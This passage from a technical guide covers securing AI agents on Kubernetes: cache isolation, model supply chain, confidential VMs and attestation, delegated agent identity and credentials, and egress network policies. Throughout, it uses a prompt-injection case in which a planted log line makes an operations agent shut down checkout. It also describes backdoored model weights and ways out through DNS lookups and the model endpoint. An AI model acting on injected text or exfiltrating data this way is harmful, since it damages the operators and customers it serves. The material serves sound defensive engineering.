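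Agents fall somewhere in between. Many tenants may use the same long system prompt and tool descriptions, and with separate caches the server would have to process these once for each tenant. But an agent also resends its own history with every model call, and a separate cache still saves the server from reprocessing that history. The extra processing should therefore be greatest on a tenant's first call and much less later in a long investigation.

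Both research groups designed alternatives to full separation, so they had a reason to emphasise its drawbacks. Chu and colleagues' system shares text only after classifiers judge that it isn't private. Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, shares all text, but it delays replies when someone tries many continuations of a sensitive prefix. In their tests, no attack succeeded more than 0.4% of the time. The first legitimate request got its first token in 150 milliseconds, while requests during an attack waited 418 milliseconds. Addagada proposes adding the salt only where prompts start to differ and estimates that this keeps 93% of the cache's benefit, but this was tested only in simulation.

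Separate caches are easier to check than a classifier or a rule about suspicious behaviour when tenants don't trust each other. The shop's agents all belong to one company, so they could share a salt if they are allowed to see the same data.

### Model files as a supply chain

The files a model server loads can also compromise it. PyTorch, the library behind many model servers, traditionally saves models in Python's pickle format. A pickle file can contain instructions that run when a program opens it, so a malicious model file could take over the server before the model answers any prompt. Recent versions of PyTorch restrict this by default. The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only the model's numbers and a short description of them. Some models also come with their own Python code, which an administrator should review before letting the server run it.

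A model in a safe format can still be unsafe. CNCF points out that nobody can read a model's weights like source code, and that a model from a public site may have a backdoor that works only in certain situations. In an agent, such a backdoor could produce a harmful tool call without any prompt injection. CNCF also warns that a label such as "latest" may refer to a different model next month, and recommends the same version control and records of origin for models as for container images.

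A team can avoid unexpected changes by pinning the model to a digest, a hash of the file's contents. A signature adds evidence of who published that file. Neither shows that the model is harmless, so the team still needs to test it and limit what the agent can do.

If a pod downloads its model when it starts, the container image's digest covers the server program but not the weights, so neither pinning nor checking the image ensures that the pod runs the intended model. The same applies to adapters, small files that modify a model's behaviour. vLLM can load them while running, but its developers warn against enabling this where untrusted clients can reach the server.

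### Confidential virtual machines and attestation

The controls described so far assume that the hardware's owner is honest. An ordinary virtual machine protects the host from its guest, but a host administrator can still read the guest's memory. A confidential virtual machine limits that access because the processor encrypts the machine's memory and protects it against tampering. The hypervisor can then run the machine without seeing its data.

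This protection covers the CPU's memory but not the GPU's. A confidential GPU extends it to model weights and prompts by encrypting transfers and blocking access from the host.

Encryption alone doesn't tell a user which software is running inside. Attestation provides evidence of that through measurements, which are hashes of the software. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, describe the process for their system, Omega, which uses AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs:

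1. The processor measures the first program in the virtual machine before it starts.
2. That program records a measurement of each later component and stops the boot if one doesn't match the expected value.
3. The system checks the GPU's identity and firmware and sets up an encrypted connection to it.
4. The user sends a nonce, a random number for one-time use.
5. The system creates a key pair and asks the processor for a signed report. The report includes the nonce and hashes of the public key and the GPU's own report.
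6. The user checks the signatures and measurements, then completes a key exchange and encrypts all further requests.

The nonce shows that the report wasn't copied from an earlier session. Including the public key prevents the host from forwarding a genuine report while substituting its own key to read the traffic. But a correct report only identifies the software, which may still have bugs.

On a managed Kubernetes service, the cloud operator usually runs the control plane. Confidential worker nodes don't stop the operator from reading secrets stored in the control plane or changing which pods run. To keep a secret from the operator, a team would have to store it elsewhere and release it only to a machine that passes attestation.

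### Omega's design and measurements

Giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine slows start-up and limits how many agents a host can run. Bodea and colleagues measured a start-up time of about 18 seconds, and AMD's technology allows only about 500 such machines per host. Omega instead runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine with three privilege levels. A small monitor has the highest level, the platform and its orchestrator have the next, and the agents and model service have the lowest. Agents can't open network connections themselves, so every message goes through the orchestrator.

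Omega also avoids repeating the full attestation for every task. Measuring the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, but Omega can reuse these measurements. It then measures only what is new, such as the user's input and the result, which took about 0.2 seconds.

The table compares Omega with one container or virtual machine per agent. The start-up times for containers and Omega are calculated from the ratios in the paper.

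| Measure | Container | Virtual machine | Confidential virtual machine | Omega |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting an agent | 0.03 s | 6.5 s | 18.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Time to first token, Llama 3.1 8B | 20.4 ms | 22.7 ms | 31.8 ms | 31.3 ms |
| Omega's average overhead per agent turn | 36% | 7% | None: Omega was 5–20% faster | – |

Omega also used about a tenth of the memory that separate confidential machines needed. Most of its gains come from sharing one machine, so the separation between agents inside it is especially important. However, the prototype didn't include the privilege levels, and the researchers also ran their tests without the trusted boot. They estimate from a separate measurement that switching levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time. This estimate supports the claim about speed, but the main barrier between the agents and the platform remains untested.

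Bodea and colleagues verified the attestation protocol with an automated prover, assuming the hardware's reports are reliable. They exclude physical attacks and side channels. A confidential machine would therefore not prevent the prompt-cache attack if tenants inside it shared a cache, because the attacker only needs to time the replies.

### What an attested agent can still do

Even if the shop moves its agent, model and harness into a confidential virtual machine and every measurement is correct, the log-line attack still shuts down checkout. The genuine agent acts on the attacker's sentence with its own credentials. The hardware keeps the cloud operator and neighbouring tenants out of the agent's memory, but neither caused the outage.

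Bodea and colleagues acknowledge that confidential hardware can't control an agent's behaviour, so Omega also checks each message to a tool or another agent against a policy. In tests with injected instructions, attacks succeeded about 98% of the time without the policy and never with it. The researchers wrote both the attacks and the policies that block them, and they count one of the five attack types as blocked because Omega prompts the user for confirmation.

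The policy only partly restored the agent's usefulness. With the best of three models, the agent made the correct tool call in 99% of tasks without an attack, 71% with injected text, and 81% when the policy was also on. Each check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for a model call. A team could run the same kind of check in an ordinary cluster if it trusts the cloud operator not to tamper with the check.

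## Identity and credentials for agents

In the log-line attack, the agent used its own credentials to shut down checkout on instructions from someone with no rights in the cluster. To prevent this, a team has to decide whose rights apply to each request and where to keep the credentials that grant them.

### The confused deputy

Shared computers had this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. A compiler there could write to any file in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, not the user's, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

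A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its broad rights for something they couldn't do themselves. Hardy's example is a compiler, and he traces its mistake to its two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own permission to write in its directory. The compiler had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file.

Checking for the billing file's name wouldn't have protected the directory's other sensitive files or any added later. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities (unrelated to the Linux feature of that name). A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and permits its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that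 file, so couldn't give the compiler one.

Suppose the shop's agent can restart any service. Maya, an engineer who may restart only the payments service, asks the agent to restart checkout. The API server accepts the request because the agent's service account has the right to do this. Maya has exceeded her own rights, perhaps without meaning to.

The compiler ran fixed code, so a programmer could specify the right authority for each file. A team could tell an agent's model to check each user's rights first, but an attacker's text could change the model's decision. Software outside the model should therefore decide whose rights apply, which requires identifying both the agent and the user.

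### How a pod gets an identity

A pod's basic identity is its service account. Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* describes how the pod gets a token for it:

1. An admission controller adds a volume for the token to the new pod. If nobody has chosen a service account, it assigns the namespace's default one.
2. The kubelet requests a token from the API server and puts it in the volume.
3. A program in the pod reads the token and sends it with its requests.
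4. The API server checks the token, including whether the pod still exists.
5. The kubelet replaces the token before it expires.

Each token has an audience, the service meant to accept it. The automatic token is for the API server, so any other service that checks the audience will reject it. A pod that needs to access another service, such as a secrets vault, can request a separate short-lived token for that audience, as Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* explains. An attacker who steals a token meant for the vault can't use it to call the API server.

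Red Hat (2026) says that most agent pods don't need to call the API server, so a team can leave out the pods' automatic token, as in the hardened sandbox. Podala Narasimha also recommends a separate service account for every agent and every type of tool server, so that a permission granted to one doesn't extend to the others.

### How long the tokens last

Red Hat's *Zero trust AI agents on Kubernetes* (2026) describes service account tokens as long-lived by default, but the Kubernetes documentation gives a default lifetime of one hour. Red Hat's description has some basis because, before version 1.22, Kubernetes automatically created tokens that never expired, and administrators can still create them by hand.

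The newer tokens expire, but often later than the documentation suggests. According to Tenable's *1.2.30 Ensure that the --service-account-extend-token-expiration parameter is set to false*, Kubernetes by default extends token lifetimes to one year to ease the transition from the older kind. The extension applies to tokens that the admission controller adds to pods, according to documentation from Gardener, a project for managing Kubernetes clusters. It also overrides the maximum lifetime an administrator has set.

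The kubelet still refreshes the token inside the pod, but a thief could keep using an old copy. The copy stops working when Kubernetes deletes the pod, so an agent in a pod that runs for months could leak a token that works for months. In InfoQ's example Job, which has a 15-minute limit and a one-hour deletion delay, a stolen token could work for up to about 75 minutes. Turning off the extension restores the shorter lifetime, which most benefits clusters that run long-lived agents.

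Services outside the cluster can check a token's signature without contacting the API server. According to the Kubernetes documentation, services that do this will accept the token until it expires, even if the pod no longer exists. To check whether the pod still exists, a service has to query the API server.

### Cloud roles and SPIFFE certificates

An agent may also need access to cloud resources, such as a storage bucket. A team can provide this through federation, in which the cloud provider accepts the pod's Kubernetes identity and returns temporary credentials for a cloud role, so the team doesn't have to store a permanent cloud key in the cluster. Amazon, Microsoft and Google support this on their Kubernetes services.

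They differ in where an administrator links a service account to a role. Podala Narasimha wants the platform team to control this link. Otherwise an agent that can edit its own namespace might give itself more cloud permissions by changing an annotation on its service account.

SPIFFE is a standard for workload identities that work across clusters and cloud providers. Each workload gets a name in the form of a web address and a certificate that proves the name. One agent in Red Hat's trial of Kagenti, an agent platform discussed below, had this name:

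`spiffe://localtest.me/ns/beeai-team/sa/beeai-coordinator`

A workload's SPIFFE ID identifies the organisation's trust domain, followed by the Kubernetes namespace and the service account. A SPIRE server issues certificates containing this ID, which two services can use to verify each other and encrypt their connection. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the certificates last one hour and renew automatically.

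Slides from the PyTorch Conference (2026) describe a registration entry that maps a service account to a SPIFFE name. Two pods that share a service account presumably get the same name, so a SPIFFE identity is only as specific as the service account behind it. A hijacked agent still has its valid certificate.

### A token that names the user and the agent

A tool can't determine from a workload identity which person made the request. According to Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026), agents on Kubernetes today log in with a fixed ID and secret, and their calls to tools carry no user identity. Some tools rely on shared tokens with broad access. Red Hat doesn't say how many deployments it examined.

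A simple way to tie an agent's requests to a user is to give the agent the user's own token. The agent then has all of the user's rights, and a tool can't tell the two apart. OAuth, a family of standards for granting limited access to services, offers an alternative called token exchange. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al., RFC 8693) distinguishes between impersonation, where the agent appears to be the user, and delegation, where the agent keeps its own identity and acts for the user.

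Suppose Maya asks the agent to restart payments:

1. Maya logs in and receives a token.
2. A gateway sends Maya's token and the agent's token to the authorisation server, and requests a new token for the restart tool.
3. The authorisation server validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Maya. Maya's token can include a `may_act` field that identifies who may do so.
4. The server issues a signed token for both of them, and the gateway sends it to the tool with the request.

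The contents of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://restart-tool.shop.example",
  "exp": 1793880300,
  "scope": "restart",
  "sub": "maya@shop.example",
  "act": { "sub": "ops-agent" }
}
```

The `sub` field identifies Maya, the person the agent is acting for, and `act` identifies the agent. The other fields specify who issued the token, which service should accept it, when it expires and what it permits. One example token in the standard expires after 60 seconds.

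Token exchange doesn't cancel the original tokens, and revoking one of them later doesn't necessarily revoke the new one. The authorisation server should also authenticate whoever requests an exchange. Otherwise, someone with a stolen token could exchange it for tokens to other services.

In Red Hat's demonstration, a proxy beside the agent service makes the exchange, so the agent's code doesn't need to handle it. But the resulting token puts the agent in `sub` and the user in `act`, the reverse of the standard. Red Hat's own services account for this, but another company's service might treat the agent as the user whose rights apply and record Maya as acting for it.

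### What the user and the agent may do together

The tool still has to work out what this pair may do. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) uses the intersection of their rights, meaning that an action needs both the user's permission and the agent's:

effective rights = user's rights ∩ agent's rights

Maya can restart and scale payments but has no rights over other services. Suppose the team has allowed the agent to restart every service but removed its permission to scale them.

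| Action | Maya | Agent | Maya through the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart payments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restart checkout | No | Yes | No |
| Scale payments | Yes | No | No |

Maya can no longer use the agent to restart checkout. If she needs to scale payments, she has to do it herself.

Limiting the agent to the rights it shares with the user stops the user from borrowing the agent's rights, but only partly protects against prompt injection. If Maya asks the agent to investigate payments, an attacker can still use a log line to make it restart payments, because both she and the agent have that right. If an administrator with full rights starts the investigation, the agent keeps all its own rights, so the attacker can make it restart checkout too.

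The method also requires a user. Red Hat's demonstration rejects any request without one, but an alert often starts an operations agent when no user is present. The team then has to give the agent some rights of its own or wait for an engineer to approve the action. Automatically using the on-call engineer's identity would pass the software's check, but it would attribute the agent's actions to someone who hadn't requested them.

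Podala Narasimha suggests letting the agent name the user in Kubernetes' built-in impersonation headers. RBAC then applies the user's permissions, and the audit log records both the agent and the user. A narrow role should limit which users the agent can name.

But this replaces the agent's rights with the user's instead of limiting the agent to the rights they share. If Maya can scale payments, the agent can too whenever it acts as her. Podala Narasimha's example admission rule blocks scaling to zero only for requests from the agents' service accounts. It would probably miss a request that the agent sends as Maya, because Kubernetes treats that request as hers. The team would have to enforce the agent's own limits before the request reaches the API server, or write an admission rule that also covers these requests.

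### What is lost when one agent delegates to another

When one agent passes part of its work to another, a token can record this using nested `act` fields, as defined in RFC 8693. The outermost field identifies the current agent, and the inner fields identify earlier ones.

Under the standard, these earlier agents are "informational only", and services must not use them in access decisions. Red Hat instead allows only the rights that everyone in the chain has. An example with the users and agents from Red Hat's demonstration shows that the two approaches can give different results.

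Bob can read Finance and Admin documents. He asks an agent called summarizer-tech, which can read Finance and Engineering documents, to do some work. It passes the work to reviewer-general, which can read everything.

| Method | Whose rights count | Documents the second agent can read |
|---|---|---|
| Red Hat's | Bob, summarizer-tech and reviewer-general | Finance |
| RFC 8693, without a narrower scope | Bob and reviewer-general | Finance and Admin |

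Under the standard's rule, the second agent, reviewer-general, regains access to Admin documents that the first agent, summarizer-tech, couldn't read. An attacker who has hijacked summarizer-tech could use it to request those documents through reviewer-general.

The authorisation server can prevent this without breaking the standard's rule by narrowing `scope` at each exchange. Here, it would issue a token for Finance documents only, and the document service would enforce that limit without considering the earlier agents. RFC 8693 doesn't require the server to narrow the scope, so the team has to configure it to do so.

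The history is also only as reliable as the authorisation server, which signs the whole token. The earlier agents don't sign their own steps, so a service can't independently verify that each delegation took place. The token also leaves out why each agent delegated the work. It may show that Bob's request led to reviewer-general's action, but not that a sentence in a document changed the task.

### Three places for a secret

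Many databases, chat services and model providers don't accept Kubernetes tokens or SPIFFE certificates, so the password or key for each has to be stored somewhere. The table compares three places to store it, assuming an attacker controls the agent.

| Place | What the attacker gets | How long it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's container | The key itself | Until someone replaces or revokes the key |
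| A vault that issues a key for each task | A temporary key | Until the key expires or the vault revokes it |
| The tool server or a proxy | No key, but any operation the server allows | While the attacker controls the agent |

Storing permanent keys in the container is the weakest option. An attacker can copy them and use them from another machine long after the agent has stopped. Red Hat cites a finding that 70% of leaked secrets still worked two years later.

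A vault shortens that period, but the agent still receives a working key, which an attacker who has taken over the agent can use immediately. An investigation can last up to 15 minutes, long enough for a program to copy a lot of data.

Keeping keys in the tool servers or a proxy, as Anthropic and GitHub do, prevents the agent from leaking them. Podala Narasimha also suggests that the tools remove keys from logs before passing the logs on, since programs sometimes log secrets by mistake.

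A tool server with broad rights can become a confused deputy, because it carries out requests from an agent that an attacker may control. It needs to check the user, the agent and the requested action on every request.

### A gateway that issues temporary keys

Red Hat's *The last mile* (2026) combines a central store of secrets with temporary keys. A credential gateway holds the permanent keys, while agents receive only temporary ones. For Amazon's S3 storage service, it works like this:

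1. The agent sends the gateway a token that identifies the user and the agent.
2. The gateway works out the intersection of their rights.
3. The gateway requests temporary credentials from AWS and attaches a session policy that contains only those rights.
4. AWS returns credentials that permit only what both the session policy and the gateway's cloud role allow.
5. The agent uses them to access S3 directly. They expire after 15 minutes in the demonstration.

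If the user and the agent have no rights in common, the gateway refuses before it contacts AWS.

Red Hat describes AWS as a backstop for errors in the gateway's code. If a bug lets the agent request files outside the policy, AWS will deny the request. But the gateway also writes the policy, and a bug in how it computes the intersection could make the policy too broad. AWS would then enforce only the limits of the underlying role, so the team should keep that role as narrow as possible too.

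Red Hat had built this only for S3. GitHub support should be fairly easy to add, because GitHub can issue tokens for particular repositories. Slack doesn't offer such narrow credentials, so the gateway would have to inspect each request itself. The gateway also holds permanent keys, which make it an attractive target.

For most of the shop's tools, keeping the key in the tool server seems best because the agent needs only a few operations. Temporary keys make more sense when generated code must access a service directly, for instance to process thousands of files in a bucket.

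### One vault role for every investigation

Kale's team chose HashiCorp Vault to issue credentials for each task. According to InfoQ, each Job logs in to Vault with its Kubernetes token and gets credentials that last for the length of the investigation. Each infrastructure domain has a separate path with its own access log, so the team can see, for example, when the agent fetched its network credentials.

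This doesn't seem to cover every credential. Kale says the team replaces the language model's API key by updating Vault, and new Jobs then pick up the new key. This suggests that the Jobs share one stored key. If they do, a copy stolen from one Job would still work after that Job ended.

The team also considered giving each investigation its own Vault identity, but decided to let all investigations share one role, with a policy for each domain. Managing so many identities seemed too complex for a small gain in security, since the Jobs were already short-lived and the credentials temporary.

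The drawback of a shared role became clearer when the team started using investigations in its post-incident reviews. If two investigations run at the same time and one fetches a database password for no obvious reason, Vault's log may show only that the agent fetched it. Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen password works, but they don't help the team work out which investigation fetched it.

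Kale now says the team should have used one identity per investigation from the first day, and that automation makes the extra work manageable. He gives no figures for the work or for how often the missing information mattered. Some of that information was already available, because a Job's Kubernetes token contains the name of its pod, and in his example configuration the Job's name includes the investigation's ID. A team with a shared role could start by recording the pod's name with every request to the vault.

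### Two weeks with Kagenti

Kagenti, an open-source platform that Red Hat develops, automates much of the work of setting up certificates, OAuth accounts and token exchange for every agent. Red Hat's Roy Belio spent two weeks in January 2026 running agents on an early test version. He tried two agent frameworks and three roles: coordinator, worker and critic.

Kagenti added two helper containers to each agent's pod without any configuration. One fetched and renewed the agent's SPIFFE certificate. The other registered the agent with Keycloak, an open-source identity server, so that the agent could exchange tokens. This didn't require Belio to store permanent API keys in configuration files or environment variables.

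Several gaps remained:

- **Discovery:** agents couldn't find each other, so Belio wrote their addresses into the configuration by hand.
- **Updates:** changing an agent's image in Kagenti's own configuration object didn't update the running agent.
- **Coordination:** nothing in the platform ordered the agents' tasks or handled a failure partway through a workflow.
- **Records:** a wrong port and a filter each discarded the agents' activity traces without an error message.

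A certificate can show which agent made a connection, but the team can't investigate what the agent did if its traces never arrive.

Belio considers Kagenti ready for production with single agents. This seems generous after two weeks with an alpha version, especially as he works for the company that develops it. He tested whether an unauthorised pod could connect to an agent, but doesn't report testing delegated user rights or a hijacked agent.

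A later version lets agents find each other through descriptions called agent cards, and it can check the signatures on those cards. Registering an agent doesn't give it any rights. In Red Hat's demonstration, someone could deploy an agent called summarizer-everything, but it couldn't read any protected documents until an administrator added it to the access policy. TechTarget reports that Red Hat has since announced SPIFFE identities for agents in its commercial product, Red Hat AI 3.4.

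### Standards for agent identity in late 2026

NIST was still deciding what to do about agent identity. In February 2026 it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which outlines a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to the description of *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a November talk by Galluzzo (2026), one of the paper's authors.

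By mid-November, NIST had released a summary of the comments and opened a website for the project's documents. On the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST was still asking for views on the project's scope and on whether to build a demonstration. (The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper used "AI".) NIST had not yet published guidance that a team could follow.

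Two drafts from 2026 try to fill gaps in RFC 8693, an existing standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing standards lack a consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user across different kinds of token. It proposes one, and also covers how to label the type of actor, such as a person or a program.

Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving and validating a chain of agents from one token exchange to the next. They propose six variants, which differ in how much of the chain a service can see and whether the service can verify it.

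Both drafts are individual proposals, not IETF standards. McGuinness's draft was due to expire on 1 November 2026 and Prasad and colleagues' on 17 December, although publishing a new version renews a draft. A team can use RFC 8693 now for one user and one agent. For longer chains, it would have to define its own rules, which another company's services might not follow.

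## Network limits on what an agent can reach

An agent's credentials limit what it can do only at services that check them. A hijacked agent can send stolen data to an attacker's server without any credentials, so the team has to block that connection in the network. These egress limits cover only the external communication part of Meta's Rule of Two, so they wouldn't stop the log-line attack, which happens inside the cluster.

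### Building an agent's allowlist

By default, a Kubernetes pod can open connections to any address. Cilium, a widely used network plug-in, can restrict these connections. Once a policy with egress rules selects a pod, the pod can connect only to destinations that a rule allows, according to Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies*.

Podala Narasimha starts with a policy that denies all traffic in and out of the namespaces for agents and sandboxes. This policy should select every pod in those namespaces, because his allowlist selects only pods labelled as agents. Without the deny-all policy, a pod missing that label would keep unrestricted access.

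The agent then needs three destinations:

1. The cluster's DNS server, which looks up the addresses behind host names. Without it, the agent can't find the other two destinations by name.
2. The tool gateway, which receives all of the agent's tool calls and passes them to the tool servers. The agent has no route to the Kubernetes API server, so code in its pod couldn't use a service account token there even if someone had left one in the pod.
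3. The model endpoint, the address where the provider answers model calls.

The Cilium policy below adapts Podala Narasimha's example for the shop:

```yaml
apiVersion: cilium.io/v2
kind: CiliumNetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: ops-agent-allowlist
  namespace: agents
spec:
  endpointSelector:
    matchLabels: {app: ops-agent}
  egress:
  - toEndpoints:            # 1. name lookup
    - matchLabels:
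        k8s:io.kubernetes.pod.namespace: kube-system
        k8s-app: kube-dns
    toPorts:
    - ports: [{port: "53", protocol: ANY}]
      rules:
        dns:
        - matchName: gateway.tool-gateway.svc.cluster.local
        - matchName: bedrock-runtime.us-west-2.amazonaws.com
  - toEndpoints:            # 2. tool gateway
    - matchLabels:
        k8s:io.kubernetes.pod.namespace: tool-gateway
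    toPorts:
    - ports: [{port: "8080", protocol: TCP}]
  - toFQDNs:                # 3. model endpoint
    - matchName: bedrock-runtime.us-west-2.amazonaws.com
    toPorts:
    - ports: [{port: "443", protocol: TCP}]
```

The second rule covers every pod in the gateway's namespace, so the tool servers should have their own namespace. Otherwise, the agent might be able to call them directly. The original example also lets the agent look up any name, whereas this version allows only two.

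Sandboxes for generated code usually cannot connect to outside destinations. If a task needs the internet, Podala Narasimha proposes sending the traffic through a proxy that inspects it and asking a person to approve the access.

### Rules on addresses and rules on host names

Standard Kubernetes policies control traffic by IP address and port, according to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*. This works for a database with a fixed address. A cloud service, such as one that hosts the agent's model, may have many addresses and change them without notice, so an administrator would have to keep updating the list of allowed addresses. If the list is out of date, the agent loses access to its model. Allowing the provider's whole address range avoids the updates but also lets the agent reach many other services.

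Host-name rules let the administrator write the name instead. AWS's *Use Network Policies with EKS Auto Mode* describes the steps on Amazon's service:

1. The agent asks for the address of the model endpoint.
2. A proxy checks the name against the allowlist and passes permitted lookups to the cluster's DNS server, which gets the answer from an outside resolver.
3. The answer contains one or more addresses and a time limit on their validity.
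4. The node adds those addresses to a table in its kernel.
5. When the agent opens a connection, a small program on the pod's network interface checks the destination against the table.

The last check compares addresses, so it can't distinguish between sites that share one. Google Cloud's *Control Pod egress traffic using FQDN network policies* warns that Google's own APIs share a range of addresses. A rule that allows one of them also lets the pod connect to the others. Podala Narasimha's example for Google's service allows only the model endpoint, but the agent could probably also reach Google's storage service.

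Kubernetes' *NPEP-133*, which proposes a standard form of host-name rule, supports allow rules but not deny rules, because a plug-in would let some forbidden traffic through a deny rule if it hasn't seen every address that belongs to a site. Under an allow rule, the missing addresses cause it to block some legitimate traffic. The proposal also requires plug-ins that learn addresses by watching lookups to trust only the designated DNS server. Otherwise an attacker could forge an answer that links a permitted name to the attacker's address.

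### Can anyone write the list in advance?

In the InfoQ article, Kale argues that nobody can list in advance what an agent will need. An administrator can write that list for an agent that works with known systems, as Kale's does, but every investigation then has access to everything on it.

A tool gateway shortens the agent's list of allowed destinations to three, whether the agent investigates one domain or five. Each tool server has its own list, which for the log tool includes the log store. Tool servers are ordinary programs with fixed destinations, so an administrator can write these policies in advance.

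The agent's choices are still open-ended, but it now makes them through tool calls to the gateway. Unlike a network policy, the gateway can check which user and investigation each call belongs to. But if the gateway allows every tool in every investigation, the agent has as much access as before.

A tool that fetches arbitrary web pages remains an exception because its destinations are unknown. The team can run it in a separate pod without private data or credentials, but the agent could still put private data in the web addresses it gives the tool. The proxy and approval step that Podala Narasimha suggests for sandboxes would also help, though an engineer who must approve every page will soon stop reading the requests.

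### Allowing a connection and allowing a request

A network rule determines whether two programs may connect. It doesn't control what they send each other once connected, as Red Hat's trial of Kagenti showed.

Kagenti uses a service mesh, a set of proxies that encrypt and control traffic between pods. One proxy on each node verifies the pods' SPIFFE certificates and applies rules based on namespaces. Belio tried to call an agent from a test pod in a namespace that the rules didn't allow, and the proxy reset the connection before any HTTP exchange. Pods in the agents' own namespace and Kagenti's control components could connect.

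Belio also found that the node proxy ignored a rule limiting callers to the HTTP methods GET and POST, because it doesn't enforce rules on the content of HTTP requests. That requires a second kind of proxy, called a waypoint, for each service that needs such rules. He decided that limits by namespace were enough for his trial, so the agents in that namespace could send each other any kind of request. A hijacked coordinator could have sent anything to a worker.

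Microsoft gives an example of request-level rules on its Kubernetes service. If an attacker takes over a shop's front end and tries to delete an inventory item, the network blocks the request. A payment service can likewise accept only POST requests to one path. A connection-level rule would have to allow the traffic in both cases because the services have a legitimate reason to communicate.

Some proxies work between these levels. When a program opens an encrypted connection, it normally sends the site's name unencrypted. According to Microsoft's *Use FQDN filtering in network rules*, Azure's firewall can use this name to distinguish two sites at the same address. But the calling program supplies the name, so hostile code may give a false one.

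| Level | What the control examines | What it can't tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Address and port, or the caller's certificate | Reading data and deleting it |
| Site name | The name sent at the start of an encrypted connection | Different requests to the same site |
| Request | HTTP method and path | Safe and harmful values in the same kind of request |

The Kubernetes proposal lists two drawbacks of request-level rules. They work only with protocols the proxy understands, and inspecting the traffic can slow it down. To inspect encrypted requests to an outside service, the proxy also has to decrypt them, so the team has to trust it with the agent's data and credentials in readable form.

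Even a request-level rule might not protect checkout, because a request to scale it to zero has the same method and path as a harmless one. The tool gateway or an admission rule should check the number of copies.

### Host-name rules on the three large services

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all document host-name rules for their managed Kubernetes services, but the rules have different requirements.

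| | Amazon EKS | Microsoft AKS | Google GKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the rules work | Only on nodes that EKS Auto Mode starts | Clusters with Azure's Cilium-based networking and a paid add-on | Clusters with GKE Dataplane V2 |
| Lookups of unlisted names | The service filters them | The service checks them before forwarding | The service allows them |
| Wildcards | Patterns such as `*.amazonaws.com` | A leading wildcard, such as `*.example.com` | One level, so `*.company.com` doesn't match `eu.api.company.com` |
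| Documented limit | No effect on other nodes in a mixed cluster | Possible slowdown above 1,000 requests per second | 50 addresses per policy |

AWS announced host-name rules for EKS Auto Mode in *Amazon EKS introduces enhanced network security policies* (2025). Ordinary nodes with Amazon's network plug-in still need Cilium or an egress proxy to apply such rules. Podala Narasimha's October 2026 comparison says EKS has no host-name rules of its own, which is correct for these ordinary nodes but not for Auto Mode. A team with a mixed cluster should run its agents only on Auto Mode nodes.

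He also gives GKE's limit as 50 addresses per host name, but Google Cloud applies that limit to each policy and lists a separate quota of 100 addresses per host name. A policy for a single model endpoint may fit easily within the 50-address limit, while one that covers a dozen large websites could exceed it.

On AKS, the original example from Podala Narasimha may not work as written. It uses a lone asterisk to allow lookups of every name, and Microsoft listed that pattern as unsupported in May 2026. The August edition of the Azure China documentation no longer lists this restriction, but it isn't clear whether the change applies elsewhere.

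The meaning of a wildcard also varies between products. In Cilium, `*.example.com` covers one level of names and `**.example.com` covers all levels. In the Kubernetes proposal, a single asterisk covers all levels. Someone who copies a policy to another cluster could therefore allow more names than they intended.

### Name lookups as a way out

A DNS lookup can itself carry data out of the cluster. If a script looks up a name in an attacker's domain, the attacker's DNS server receives that name, including any data the script has put in it. A host name can contain about 250 characters, enough for a typical password or access key.

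Host-name rules often leave DNS lookups open. Google Cloud says its policies don't affect lookups, so a pod can look up any domain even if it can't connect to the address it gets back. The Kubernetes proposal also deliberately leaves out lookup filtering.

EKS Auto Mode, AKS and Cilium can restrict lookups to listed names, as the shop's policy does, but the administrator then also has to list every internal name the agent needs. Microsoft warns that filtering can break lookups in containers based on Alpine, a small Linux distribution, unless the policy also covers the longer names that Kubernetes tries first. A sandbox that makes no connections doesn't need lookups, so the team can block them all.

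Amazon's DNS Firewall adds another check for the whole private network. AWS's *Enhance Amazon EKS network security posture with DNS and admin network policies* describes it as protection against known malicious domains. This kind of blocklist won't catch a domain that an attacker has just registered.

### The model endpoint as a way out

If the model runs outside the cluster, the agent has to send its working text to the model's provider, including any customer data or secrets in the logs it reads. Podala Narasimha relies on contracts, rules about where the provider keeps the data, and tools that remove sensitive details before returning their results. Removing those details can make the agent less useful. Without customer numbers, for example, it may not notice that every failed order came from the same customer.

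A hijacked agent might also send data to an attacker's account with the same provider. The host-name rule permits connections to the provider's servers but doesn't check whose API key the agent uses, so an attacker's script could presumably include the attacker's key and upload files to that account.

The team can prevent this by sending model calls through the gateway or another proxy that always uses the team's key. The proxy also has to block any request the agent doesn't need, such as a file upload. The agent then needs no outside destination, so its policy can leave out the model's host name. But the proxy has to support every model feature the agent uses, and the agent can't call the model if the proxy fails.

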